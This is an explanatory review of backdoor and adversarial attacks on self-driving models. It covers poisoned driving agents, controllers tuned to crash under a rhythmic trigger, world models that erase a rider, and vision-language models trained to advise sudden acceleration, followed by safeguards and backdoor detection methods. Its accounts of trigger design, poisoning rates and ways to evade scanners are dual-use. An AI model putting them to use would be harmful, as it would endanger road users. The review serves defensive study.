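COptiDICE failed in every drive with the trigger. BC on hard roads failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it, so the attack had no measurable effect on whether the car arrived in that case. Some agents drove poorly even when trained without the backdoor, failing in up to 44% of drives.

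Chen and colleagues call these agents end-to-end, but the MetaDrive simulator does much of the perception for them. It gives each agent a list of 259 numbers, including its own speed, its route and the distances to surrounding vehicles. A car that has to estimate those distances from camera images might not detect the manoeuvre as accurately. When the researchers simulated fog by deleting 5% of the distance readings, COptiDICE still failed in 89% of triggered drives on medium roads. They have not tested the attack on a physical vehicle.

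Chen and colleagues also used recordings of US traffic from 2005 and 2006 to check how often the triggers occur by chance. Two cars passed simultaneously in about 0.13% of all passes, which they consider rare. A single driver would rarely meet the trigger, but if one car a day passed each of a million backdoored cars, about 1,300 of them would meet it every day, and the manufacturer would soon receive reports of unexplained left turns. The researchers tried to narrow the trigger to cars passing at a particular speed, but did not succeed.

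One of the two defences tested smooths out abrupt actions in the training data. It cut failures caused by the braking backdoor from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but the left-turn backdoor still caused failure every time. The other defence, which limits the influence of unusual training examples and adds random noise, prevented no failures.

### A controller that overreacts to one rhythm

The controller at the end of the chain may have only a few parameters, which leaves little room to store a trigger. Burbano and colleagues instead exploit the fact that every controller responds more strongly to some rhythms of input than to others. Small pushes on a child's swing build up to a large movement only if they come at the right rhythm. Similarly, a car that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead reacts more to speed changes at certain rhythms.

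Engineers call the amount of magnification at each rhythm the gain. If *G*(ω) is the gain at frequency ω, the attacker alters the recorded drives so that the controller tuned on them has the largest possible value of

max over ω of |*G*(ω)|

To avoid suspicion, the attacker also changes only part of the data, changes each value only slightly, and keeps the car stable, meaning that ordinary disturbances die away. In a lane-keeping system, altering 10% of the data points, each by at most 0.1% of the largest value in the dataset, raised the peak gain from 1 to about 2.5.

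To calculate these changes, the attacker needs a mathematical model of how the target car moves and must know how the engineers tune the controller. Burbano and colleagues attacked two common types of controller, PID and LQR. PID controllers react only to the error and its history, while LQR controllers also use measurements such as the relative speed of the car ahead.

For adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, the trigger is a car that repeatedly slows down and speeds up. The attacker drives ahead of an ordinary car, which copies its changes of speed, and the backdoored car follows behind. In one simulated example at 72 km/h, each cycle of slowing down and speeding up lasted about 11 seconds. The backdoored car reacted late each time. It was still braking when the others had begun to accelerate, and then sped up to 100 km/h as they slowed. It hit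 the ordinary car at a relative speed of about 19 km/h, and the attacker's car was not involved.

Burbano and colleagues ran 140 simulations in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, at three speeds and two following distances. When the attacker accelerated and braked at 3.5 to 5 m/s², every attack on a backdoored controller caused a crash. At 3 m/s² or less, 33% of attacks on the PID controller and 78% of attacks on the LQR controller caused a crash. The same manoeuvres caused no crashes when the controllers had no backdoor. An acceleration of 3.5 m/s² takes a car from 0 to 100 km/h in about 8 seconds, so the attacker has to drive fairly aggressively to achieve the 100% crash rate.

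The attack can work even if the attacker's timing is imperfect. Random variations of up to 0.6 m/s² in the attacker's acceleration did not reduce the number of crashes, and about 60% of the crashes still occurred with variations of up to 1 m/s².

In lane keeping, the trigger is a series of evenly spaced patches on the road that make the car misjudge the centre of its lane, first to one side and then to the other. With a backdoored PID controller, the car swung until 62% of its width, or about 1.3 metres, was in the opposing lane. With a backdoored LQR controller, the figure was 43%. It was 0% with a clean controller because the researchers set the strength of the disturbance so that a clean car would just touch the lane marking.

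They then checked whether a standard testing tool would find the cruise-control backdoor. Acero searches for manoeuvres by another car that cause a crash. In 30 runs on each controller, it found one crash with PID and none with LQR. At every step, Acero chooses the action that brings the cars closest to colliding, but this attack has to let the danger ease before it builds up again. A tool that planned further ahead might do better. An engineer could also plot the controller's gain at every frequency and look for a peak, which is a standard calculation in control design. No such direct check exists for a neural network with an unknown trigger.

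The attack also worked on two small robots travelling at 1 metre per second. The attacking robot caused a crash in half of the trials when it varied its speed by up to 0.25 m/s, and in every trial when the limit was 0.5 or 0.75 m/s. The researchers ran each attack only three times.

Regularisation, one of the two defences, penalises large values when engineers tune the controller. The table shows the peak gain, converted from decibels, with and without regularisation.

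| Backdoored controller | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

It did nothing for the cruise controller with the highest gain. In the LQR method, the penalty applies to intermediate values, so the final controller can still have a sharp peak.

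The second defence, robust optimisation, works only for LQR. It assumes that the true data lie within a certain distance of the recorded data, and looks for a controller whose gain stays below a chosen limit for every dataset within that distance. Burbano and colleagues prove that a single condition covers all of these infinitely many datasets. With this defence, the poisoned cruise controller behaved almost like a clean one, and in several simulations the attacker could not cause a crash. The guarantee holds only if the attacker's changes are no larger than the engineers assumed.

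### A rider who vanishes from the forecast

An attacker can also corrupt a planner by giving it a false prediction of the next few seconds. Some newer systems use a network called a world model to predict upcoming video frames, and a separate driving module that uses the prediction to choose a path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned the world model of VaViM/VaVAM, an open-source system, without altering the driving module's training data.

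The researchers' trigger was an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet. They inserted the rider into the first four frames of each eight-frame poisoned clip. The last four frames, which the model learns to predict, were the original footage without the rider. A checker who looked only at those last frames would find nothing wrong, but the rider's disappearance would be visible in the whole clip.

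With 5% of the clips poisoned, the model removed the rider from its prediction 92.5% of the time, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on clean data. In 86.2% of cases, the model removed the rider and the driving module chose to keep going when it should have slowed or stopped, compared with 12.5% for the clean model.

Similar-looking road users sometimes activated the backdoor too. The same dangerous combination occurred with 24.6% of riders in blue and 31.4% of yellow bicycles. Real couriers in yellow could therefore expose the backdoor during testing in any city where they are common. Shuai and colleagues used recorded front-camera clips from nuScenes, and no car followed the planned paths, so their figures measure unsafe plans rather than collisions.

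### Vision-language models that give driving advice

Some experimental systems ask a vision-language model what the car should do, and other software turns the answer into steering and braking. A backdoor in the model therefore has to make it write a harmful answer. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced BadVLMDriver, the first such attack to use everyday objects as triggers. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack intended to delay the answer. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines a visual trigger with a trigger in the question.

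| Work | Models | Dataset | Trigger | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 | nuScenes | Balloon, cone, football, rose or fire hydrant | 1,000 edited images; 150 real photographs | 57–90% on edited images; 92% on balloon photographs |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, LLaMA-Adapter | DriveLM | Faint reflection | Edited images | 0–46% at 10% poisoning |
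| Wang and colleagues | DriveVLM-Base, DriveVLM-Large | DriveLM | Graffiti and a question in another language | Edited images and translated questions | 75% at 2.5% poisoning; 100% at 10% |

None of the three let a model control a moving car, even in a simulator. The datasets are also closely related, since DriveLM adds questions and answers to images from nuScenes.

Ni and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies the model and controls its training. They added the trigger objects to 3,000 street scenes with image-editing software and used a language model to rewrite the answers so that the "safe action" became sudden braking or acceleration. They then trained each model on both the edited scenes and the originals. When they left out the originals, the model gave the dangerous advice for almost every image, with or without the trigger. The originals serve the same purpose as the near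 misses in Chen and colleagues' attack.

In the best-known result, the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of 100 real photographs of people holding red balloons. A version with a balloon trigger gave the same advice on 1.1% of ordinary nuScenes images. If a car queried the model once a second, it would receive that advice about every 90 seconds, which a test driver would almost certainly notice. MiniGPT-4 with the same trigger never gave this advice on ordinary images, though its success rate on edited images was lower, at 79%.

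Liu and colleagues' attack left the model's advice correct but added a long, irrelevant preamble, such as a funny story or a software update notice. The trigger was a faint reflection of an object, such as a car or a bird, laid over the front camera image. Success varied widely across combinations of reflection and preamble, and with the share of images poisoned. With 10% of the images poisoned, Qwen2-VL never produced the story in response to a reflected person, but produced the update notice for 46% of reflected cars. In tests on LLaMA-Adapter with bicycle and car reflections, the success rate was below 3% when 5% of the images were poisoned and between 61% and 71% when 20% were.

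The delay was measured in words rather than seconds. In one case, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 177 words to 229. The time needed to generate the extra 52 words depends on the computer, and a car that waited for a 177-word answer before braking would already be too slow. A developer could also block the attack by limiting answer length.

Wang and colleagues used image-generating software to paint graffiti onto walls in the street scenes and translated the accompanying questions, for example from English into Chinese. The two changes together were meant to activate the backdoor. With 2.5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked 75% of the time on both models. The paper's headline figure of 90% is the larger model's average over poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. All the reported success rates are multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 triggered test questions.

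Most of the attack's success came from the change of language. On the larger model, a translated question alone succeeded 95% of the time on average, more often than the full trigger, while graffiti alone succeeded 12% of the time. This makes the attack hard to carry out from the street, because the developer's software would normally write the question in a car, and someone painting graffiti could not change its language. A passenger might be able to if the system accepts spoken requests.

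The backdoored models scored higher than clean ones on some measures of answer quality and lower on others. On the larger model, a score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 57 to about 64, so a developer who checked only that score might prefer the tampered model.

Vision-language-action models, a newer type, output movements directly instead of written advice. *AttackVLA* (2025) studies backdoors in these models for robots. An earlier attack made a robot open its gripper whenever the trigger appeared, and *AttackVLA* adds one that aims to produce a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. If driving systems adopt vision-language-action models, an attacker would no longer depend on other software to act on the model's written advice.

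### Whether these models drive production cars

None of these experiments tested a model from a production car. LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen2-VL and LLaMA-Adapter are general-purpose models that the researchers adapted to driving scenes. The DriveVLM that Wang and colleagues attacked is a small research model, with at most 769 million weights, that answers questions about traffic. It is unrelated to a better-known driving system of the same name by Tian and colleagues.

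However, Waymo's robotaxis already use this general type of model as one component of their driving system. A backdoor in that component would have to act through the rest of the system to influence the car's path, whereas these tests counted an attack as successful if the model produced the harmful sentence.

Ordinary controllers are much more common than vision-language models. Burbano and colleagues have begun sending their findings to companies and projects including Waymo, Zoox and openpilot, but did not test any of those developers' controllers.

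## From a wrong detection to a dangerous manoeuvre

A driving model can misread a sign in one camera frame without affecting the car. Downstream software compares each frame with earlier ones, data from other sensors may contradict the reading, and an emergency braking system or a driver can step in. Most success rates for triggers are measured on single images, without these safeguards.

The best evidence on these safeguards comes from studies of adversarial examples rather than backdoors. The safeguards act on a model's output, so they work in much the same way whatever caused the error. The main difference is that errors from a backdoor may last longer.

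### Tracking over several frames

Object detectors examine each frame separately, and they sometimes miss an object for a frame or report one that isn't there. A tracker smooths out these errors by registering an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and deleting it only after the detector has missed it in several more. Baidu's Apollo registers an object after 4 frames and deletes it after 6 missed ones, while Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses 3 and 5. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports these figures and also tests a research tracker that deletes an object after 40 missed frames.

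Wang, Luo and colleagues printed stop signs with published adversarial patterns and filmed them on the road from 4 to 45 metres away. They measured how often four detectors missed the signs, then used those rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The most effective pattern hid the sign in 71% of frames, but none of the five combinations of pattern and detector made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

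The patterns worked mainly at long range, where a missed sign does little harm. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still found it in 90% of frames, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to work at the distances that affect braking, which raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. In tests at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking strengths, one redesigned pattern caused a violation in 98% of runs, compared with 18% for the original. Tracking therefore protects a car well against an attack designed for single images, but poorly against one designed for the whole system. Someone planting a backdoor could do the same by poisoning images that show the sign at the size it appears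 from those distances.

In *AdROD* (2026), a simulated car approaches a stop sign that carries one of the redesigned patterns. One version of the *AdROD* defence detects an attack only after it has lost a tracked sign for several frames. At high speed, waiting for those frames uses up braking distance.

### Sign attacks on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four commercially available cars. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which four of these five models they tested: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

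The researchers reproduced three methods (RP₂, SIB and FTE) for printing adversarial examples as stickers that hide a sign from a detector. They had no access to the cars' training data or models, so they designed each sticker to fool one of two public detectors and tested whether it would also fool the cars.

Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, with one recognising both. Three methods, two public detectors and five pairs of car and sign gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

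| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Car remembers signs it has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. FTE had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars here. The two successful attacks, one using RP₂ and one using SIB, worked in all three runs. RP₂'s original paper had reported a 19% success rate on unfamiliar models, so a commercial system can be easier to fool than an academic one.

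The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the empty spot. Three of the cars behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. A tracker typically keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its location.

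Sign memory can't explain all the failed attacks, because C1 had no such memory and still resisted all six, while C2 had it and was fooled twice. Some of the stickers probably didn't work on the cars' detectors.

The researchers also tested the cars at 5 mph (8 km/h), much slower than ordinary driving. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with less than 4 seconds at 50 km/h, so the cars had far more frames in which to recognise each sign. The researchers recorded what the dashboard displayed, not whether a car braked. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but this figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

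### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

If a car keeps detected signs in memory, an attacker needs only one false detection to make it register a sign that isn't there, but to hide a real sign, the attacker must prevent the car from detecting it at any point during the approach.

Wang, Xie and colleagues express this in a formula. Divide the approach into *m* periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and suppose the attack succeeds with probability *x* in each. Then

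chance of hiding a sign = *x*ᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the chance of hiding a sign is 3.1% and the chance of faking one is 96.9%. The usual score, which averages success over all images, would be 50% for both attacks, which is about 47 percentage points too high for hiding and too low for faking.

The gap can reach 50 points if success varies with distance. For example, an attack that always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half has an average success rate of 50%. It would never succeed in hiding a real sign, because the car always recognises the sign in the near half, but it would always succeed in faking one, because the car memorises the fake sign in the far half.

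The full formula allows for such differences by dividing the distance *d* at which the detector can see the sign into *n* stretches, with a success rate *f*ᵢ in each:

chance of hiding a sign = ∏ *f*ᵢ^(*d*/(*n v t*))

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the time it needs to memorise a sign, and ∏ is the product over all the stretches. A faster car passes through fewer memorising periods, so the exponent shrinks and hiding becomes easier.

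Wang, Xie and colleagues applied the formula to stop sign stickers designed with full knowledge of the target detector:

| Method | Average success per image | Estimated success against a car with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has a version that fakes a stop sign. Its average success rate per image was about a third of the hiding version's, but its estimated success rate against a car with sign memory was 87.6%, almost twice the hiding version's.

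These estimates come from multiplying probabilities, which assumes that success in one period doesn't affect the chance of success in the next. If an attack instead worked for the whole approach or not at all, the chance of hiding a sign in the first example would be 50%, the same as the average per image.

The yellow sticker in BadNets both hides a stop sign and fakes a speed limit sign, so it fits neither category. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, but they point out that the outcome would depend on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. If the car keeps its first reading, the sticker has to work from the greatest distance at which the car can read the sign, where a Post-it note would be hard to see. If later readings count, the sticker might have to work only close up, but the dashboard could then show both signs or switch between them, which might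 alert a driver.

### Ten wrong frames in a row

Whether a trigger changes how the car drives depends heavily on whether its successes are consecutive or scattered at random. At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres a second, so a trigger that works within 20 metres is in range for about 1.4 seconds, or 43 frames at 30 frames a second. If the trigger works in 60% of those frames and the car responds only to ten wrong frames in a row, consecutive successes would make the car respond, but randomly scattered ones usually would not.

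If the frames are independent, the attack succeeds in all ten frames of a given run with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The 43 frames contain 34 overlapping runs of ten, so the chance that at least one run succeeds is about 8%. If all the frames in an approach succeed or fail together, the chance is 60% for a given run and for the whole approach. A tracker that requires 40 wrong frames would almost always stop the attack in the independent case, but would not reduce its chance of success in the other.

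The second case probably fits a backdoor better. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a model usually produces the same output for both. The conditions that make a trigger fail, such as a bad angle, poor light or too much distance, also change slowly compared with the frame rate.

The physical tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues support this. Their printed picture of a basketball activated the backdoor in 38% of frames on average across five distances, but the rate ranged from zero to 90% depending on the distance. If every frame had an independent 38% chance, the backdoor would activate in all ten frames of a given run about once in 17,000 attempts. At the best distance, it would do so about 35% of the time, even if the frames there were independent. The published results include only totals for each distance, so we can't tell whether the failures at a given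 distance came in consecutive frames.

An attacker can also train a backdoor to respond to a trigger that stays in view. The vanishing-rider attack by Shuai and colleagues succeeded 86.2% of the time when the rider appeared in all four input frames, as in the poisoned clips. The rate fell to 64.8% in a test that included clips with the rider in only some of those frames. The manoeuvres that Chen, Feng and colleagues used as triggers take time, so they do not depend on a single frame.

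In practice, a trigger near the edge of its range may work in one frame and fail in the next because of vibration, motion blur or a passing shadow. In this example, the real chance of ten wrong frames in a row should therefore lie between 8% and 60%, probably nearer 60%. Similarity between consecutive frames also helps adversarial stickers, but someone who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger and train the model on it at many distances and angles.

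In their simulations, Wang, Luo and colleagues removed detections at random, at the rate measured for each distance, and so treated the frames as independent. If the real detectors missed the sign in long runs of consecutive frames, a tracker would have been more likely to lose it than in the simulations.

Even a perfectly persistent trigger can take effect too late. A car braking at *a* metres per second squared from speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. At 50 km/h, that is about 16 metres with hard braking (6 m/s²). If the trigger is at the stop line and works only within 20 metres, the attacker has less than 4 metres, or about 8 frames, to hide the sign before the car must brake. With gentler braking (3.4 m/s²), the car would start to slow down 28 metres away, before the trigger could work. This trigger would be better suited to making the car swerve or brake unnecessarily.

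### Emergency braking and the driver

If a wrong output reaches the steering or the brakes, a separate safety system or a person may still prevent a crash. To measure how often this happens, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) connected openpilot to a driving simulator in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. The simulated car approached a slower vehicle at 50 mph (80 km/h). The researchers changed the driving model's outputs directly, using error sizes from earlier work on adversarial patches. One attack made the vehicle ahead seem farther away, another bent the intended path by 3%, and a third did both.

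The false distance persisted for as long as the patch would have been in view, so this is close to the case where all frames fail together. Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. The table shows the share of these accidents that different safeguards prevented. Most entries are based on 120 runs.

| Safeguard | False distance | False path | Both |
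|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency braking using the corrupted data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

In the false-distance attack, emergency braking prevented every accident when it had its own sensor, but failed to prevent about four in five when it relied on the same corrupted distance as the rest of the system. Chen, Xiao and colleagues report that some cars have a separate sensor for emergency braking, some use the driving model's predictions, and some switch emergency braking off while driver assistance is active.

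Steering errors were harder to correct because emergency braking isn't meant to keep a car in its lane. It helped only when the car happened to be closing in on the vehicle ahead. A backdoor that steers the car off course, like the one that sent Han and colleagues' small vehicle into roadside trees, is therefore more likely to cause harm than one that hides a car from the model.

A driver's ability to prevent accidents depends heavily on attention. Drivers who reacted within one second prevented 78% of the accidents caused by a false path, compared with 40% for those who took 3.5 seconds. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. In the combined attack, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding emergency braking and limits on commands reduced this to 52%. Emergency braking had priority over the driver, so it could override a correction that would have kept the car in its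 lane.

Openpilot limits commanded acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s². These limits would reduce the effect of a backdoor that triggers sudden acceleration, but a small steering error can stay within the permitted range and still take a car out of its lane.

The simulated drivers followed fixed rules, and real drivers may do better or worse. Without any attack, Openpilot crashed or left its lane in 12 of 120 runs, 10 of them in a scenario where the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop. Some of the accidents in the attacked runs might therefore have happened anyway.

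### Other sensors and maps

A second sensor provides an independent check only if the attacker can't influence both readings. Many cars combine camera and LiDAR data in a single learned detector, and a backdoor in that detector can hide a car even though the detector uses both sensors, as in Chaturvedi and colleagues' attack. That backdoor would not affect a radar that feeds a separate braking system.

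Emergency braking doesn't make up for a missed stop sign, since there may be no obstacle in the road to detect. A map could, but consumer cars may not use one for this purpose. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 found no mention of any source other than the camera. They put up their test signs temporarily on a car park roof, so no map could have helped the cars in that experiment.

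Most safeguards make a car more cautious, so they do little to stop an attack that causes unnecessary braking. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested this kind of attack on simulated cars that share sensor data with each other. One car sent slightly altered data to another, which had separate programs for detection, tracking, prediction and control. As with signs, it was easier to invent a hazard than to hide one. When the attack made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the receiving car's lane, the receiving car braked for no reason on 9 of 12 roads. When it made a stopped vehicle appear to be out of the way, the receiving car braked late in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst of these, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

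### Modular and end-to-end systems

The labels that make a modular system's errors easier to trace also leave out information. The review *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out that perception usually passes on only a box and a label. A planner that receives the label "speed limit" can't tell that the sign was a red octagon.

An end-to-end model could in principle detect the sign's octagonal shape, the stop line and the crossing traffic, and still stop. But if the attacker has poisoned recorded drives, the model may have learned to drive on despite all of them. *Argus* (2025) describes end-to-end systems as lacking the explicit safety boundaries of modular ones. Modular systems are also vulnerable. A backdoor in the controller, like the one behind Burbano and colleagues' simulated crashes, acts after the tracker and the sign memory, so neither can correct it.

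*AD²* (2026) points out that one mistake can also lead to others as the car moves. The effect isn't always harmful. *ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupted the text inputs of vision-language-action models in a closed-loop test and found that a disturbance sometimes masked one failure while causing or shifting another. The size of an error in a recorded scene therefore didn't reliably predict whether the car would crash.

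Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested small research cars that had one camera and no other sensor to check it against. When they projected false lane lines onto the track, the cars steered well away from their normal course. The cars moved at only 1 to 2 metres a second, so they had plenty of camera frames in which to recover, but the false lines stayed in view throughout.

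*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the most sustained attack on end-to-end models. A car with a screen on its back drives in front of the victim and displays adversarial patterns that nudge the victim's steering. A rear-facing camera records the victim's response, and software changes the pattern if the victim isn't turning enough. In simulation, the attack led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes.

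This attack did not use a backdoor, and a sticker or a traffic cone could not adjust itself in the same way. A backdoor trigger might not need to adjust, because the backdoor's creator can train the model to respond strongly to it from the start. A safety layer that rejects only dangerous or illegal paths might not have stopped the attack, which was designed to keep the victim driving smoothly and obeying traffic rules.

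Developers can add independent checks to an end-to-end model. *Argus* adds a monitor that checks for hazards while the car is driving and hands control to a simpler system when it finds one. The simpler system uses a standard formula for following another vehicle at a safe distance. No one can poison that formula through training data, but it depends on the other vehicle's position. If the backdoored model supplies that position, the backup system could make the same mistake.

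## Finding and removing a backdoor

### Why test driving misses a rare trigger

A test fleet can expose a backdoor only if one of its cars meets the trigger. Suppose that a yellow sticker like the attacker's appears by chance on one stop sign in a million. A fleet that passes *n* different stop signs has this chance of meeting at least one such sticker:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If one sign in a million carries the trigger sticker, a test fleet that passes 100,000 different signs has about a 10% chance of encountering it, and the fleet would need to pass about 3 million to reach 95%. Repeating the same routes adds little because the cars pass the same signs. If nobody puts a sticker on a sign until the day of the attack, earlier test driving won't reveal the backdoor.

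The engineers would also have to recognise the error as evidence of a backdoor. A classifier with 98% clean accuracy misreads about 60,000 of 3 million ordinary signs, so one misread sign with a sticker would look like another routine error. Most defences therefore check the model itself for traces of the trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to work out the trigger from the finished model and a set of clean images. It takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer for every image. In symbols, for a class *t* it looks for a mask *m* and a pattern *p* that minimise

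Σ *L*(*F*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*; *w*), *t*) + λ‖*m*‖₁

where the sum runs over the clean images *x*. The mask has a value for each pixel, from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). The sum is small when the model labels the patched images as *t*. The last term adds up the mask's values, so it grows with the size of the patch, and λ controls how strongly the search favours small patches. The weights *w* stay fixed throughout.

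Making a network classify every sign as a speed limit sign normally takes a large patch, because it has to cover most of the real sign. In a backdoored network, a small yellow square may be enough. The defender compares the patch sizes for all the classes and looks for one that is unusually small. Suppose the median size is 100 pixels, the median distance from the median is 15 pixels, and the patch for "speed limit" covers only 12 pixels. Neural Cleanse multiplies the 15 by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and divides the gap of 88 pixels by the result. The score is 4.0, and anything above 2 counts as suspicious.

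This test works best when the trigger affects images of every class. The BadNets sticker only had to turn stop signs into speed limit signs, and a defender who didn't know that might have to try every pair of true and false classes. With 43 types of sign, there are 1,806 pairs. K-Arm, one of the methods that Reese and colleagues describe, spends most of its computing time on the candidates whose patches are shrinking fastest and sometimes returns to the others at random. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

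Object detectors take even longer to search, because a trigger could affect any of the many boxes the model considers. Some older scanners averaged 50 hours per model. A newer method, ODSCAN, starts with a few likely pairs of classes, tries a patch on all the boxes for a few steps, then continues only with the boxes that respond most. It finishes in a few hundred seconds.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that this kind of search handles badly, such as a colour filter over the whole image instead of a patch. GRASP, an attack developed by some detection researchers, instead changes how the model behaves on inputs close to triggered ones, so that the search no longer leads to the trigger.

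A backdoor may be harder to hide if its trigger has to work on a real road. Reese and colleagues include a theoretical analysis in which a backdoor becomes easier to detect as more inputs activate it, including imperfect copies of the trigger. A sticker used as a trigger has to work at many distances and angles. If the analysis applies to driving models, making the sticker more reliable also makes the backdoor easier to find.

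### Examining the weights

Weight analysis doesn't require images. The defender collects many models, some clean and some with known backdoors, and calculates statistics for each, such as the average and largest weight in every layer. The defender then trains a second, simpler model to tell the two groups apart from these statistics.

Some backdoors leave a trace in the weights of the network's last layer. If a trigger makes the network classify every type of sign as a speed limit sign, a much wider range of features must count as evidence for "speed limit" than for any other label. The weights leading to that label therefore tend to have an unusually large sum.

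The result is only a probability that the model has a backdoor. A reconstructed trigger is better evidence, because an engineer can print the patch, put it on a sign and see how the model responds.

Comparing weights is also difficult because reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its answers, so two networks trained from different random starting weights may do the same job with their neurons arranged differently. Reese and colleagues report results as *AUC*, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On classifiers of German traffic signs trained from random weights, one detector had an AUC of 0.44. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised this to 0.90.

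### Blind tests by NIST

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, including image classifiers, object detectors, language models and agents that play simple games. In the early image tests, they combined pictures of traffic signs with street photographs and used coloured polygons as triggers, so the task resembled BadNets.

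Research teams used some of the models to develop detectors, which they submitted as self-contained software. NIST ran this software on models the teams had never seen, using machines with no network access. The teams could not examine the hidden models by hand or adjust a detector while it was running.

In the first four image classification rounds (2020 and 2021), the best trigger reconstruction methods had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93. The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in three later rounds.

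| Round | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, and that weight analysis worked much less well on large, complex models. A large network has more weights, so a backdoor can be spread over many small changes to them. In an experiment with one dataset and one type of trigger, weight analysis became less accurate as model size increased, although the models also differed in design.

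The drop in February 2023 may be due more to the variety of model designs and datasets than to size. The August 2022 round used two model designs and a single dataset, which made it easier to learn what a normal set of weights looks like. The February 2023 round used several datasets and a wider range of designs. Other weight-based detectors did even worse in that round, with scores as low as 0.51.

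Weight analysis also works better when the defender knows which public model the attacker started from, because the detector can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. A carmaker that trains its model from scratch has no original weights to subtract.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. When half of the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one driving model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

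Many detectors that did well on models from one round of image classification did poorly on models from another, although the task was the same. Adapting a method from images to language took considerable work. A carmaker would probably have to build its own collection of clean and backdoored driving models before it could rely on such a detector.

### Checking inputs while the car is driving

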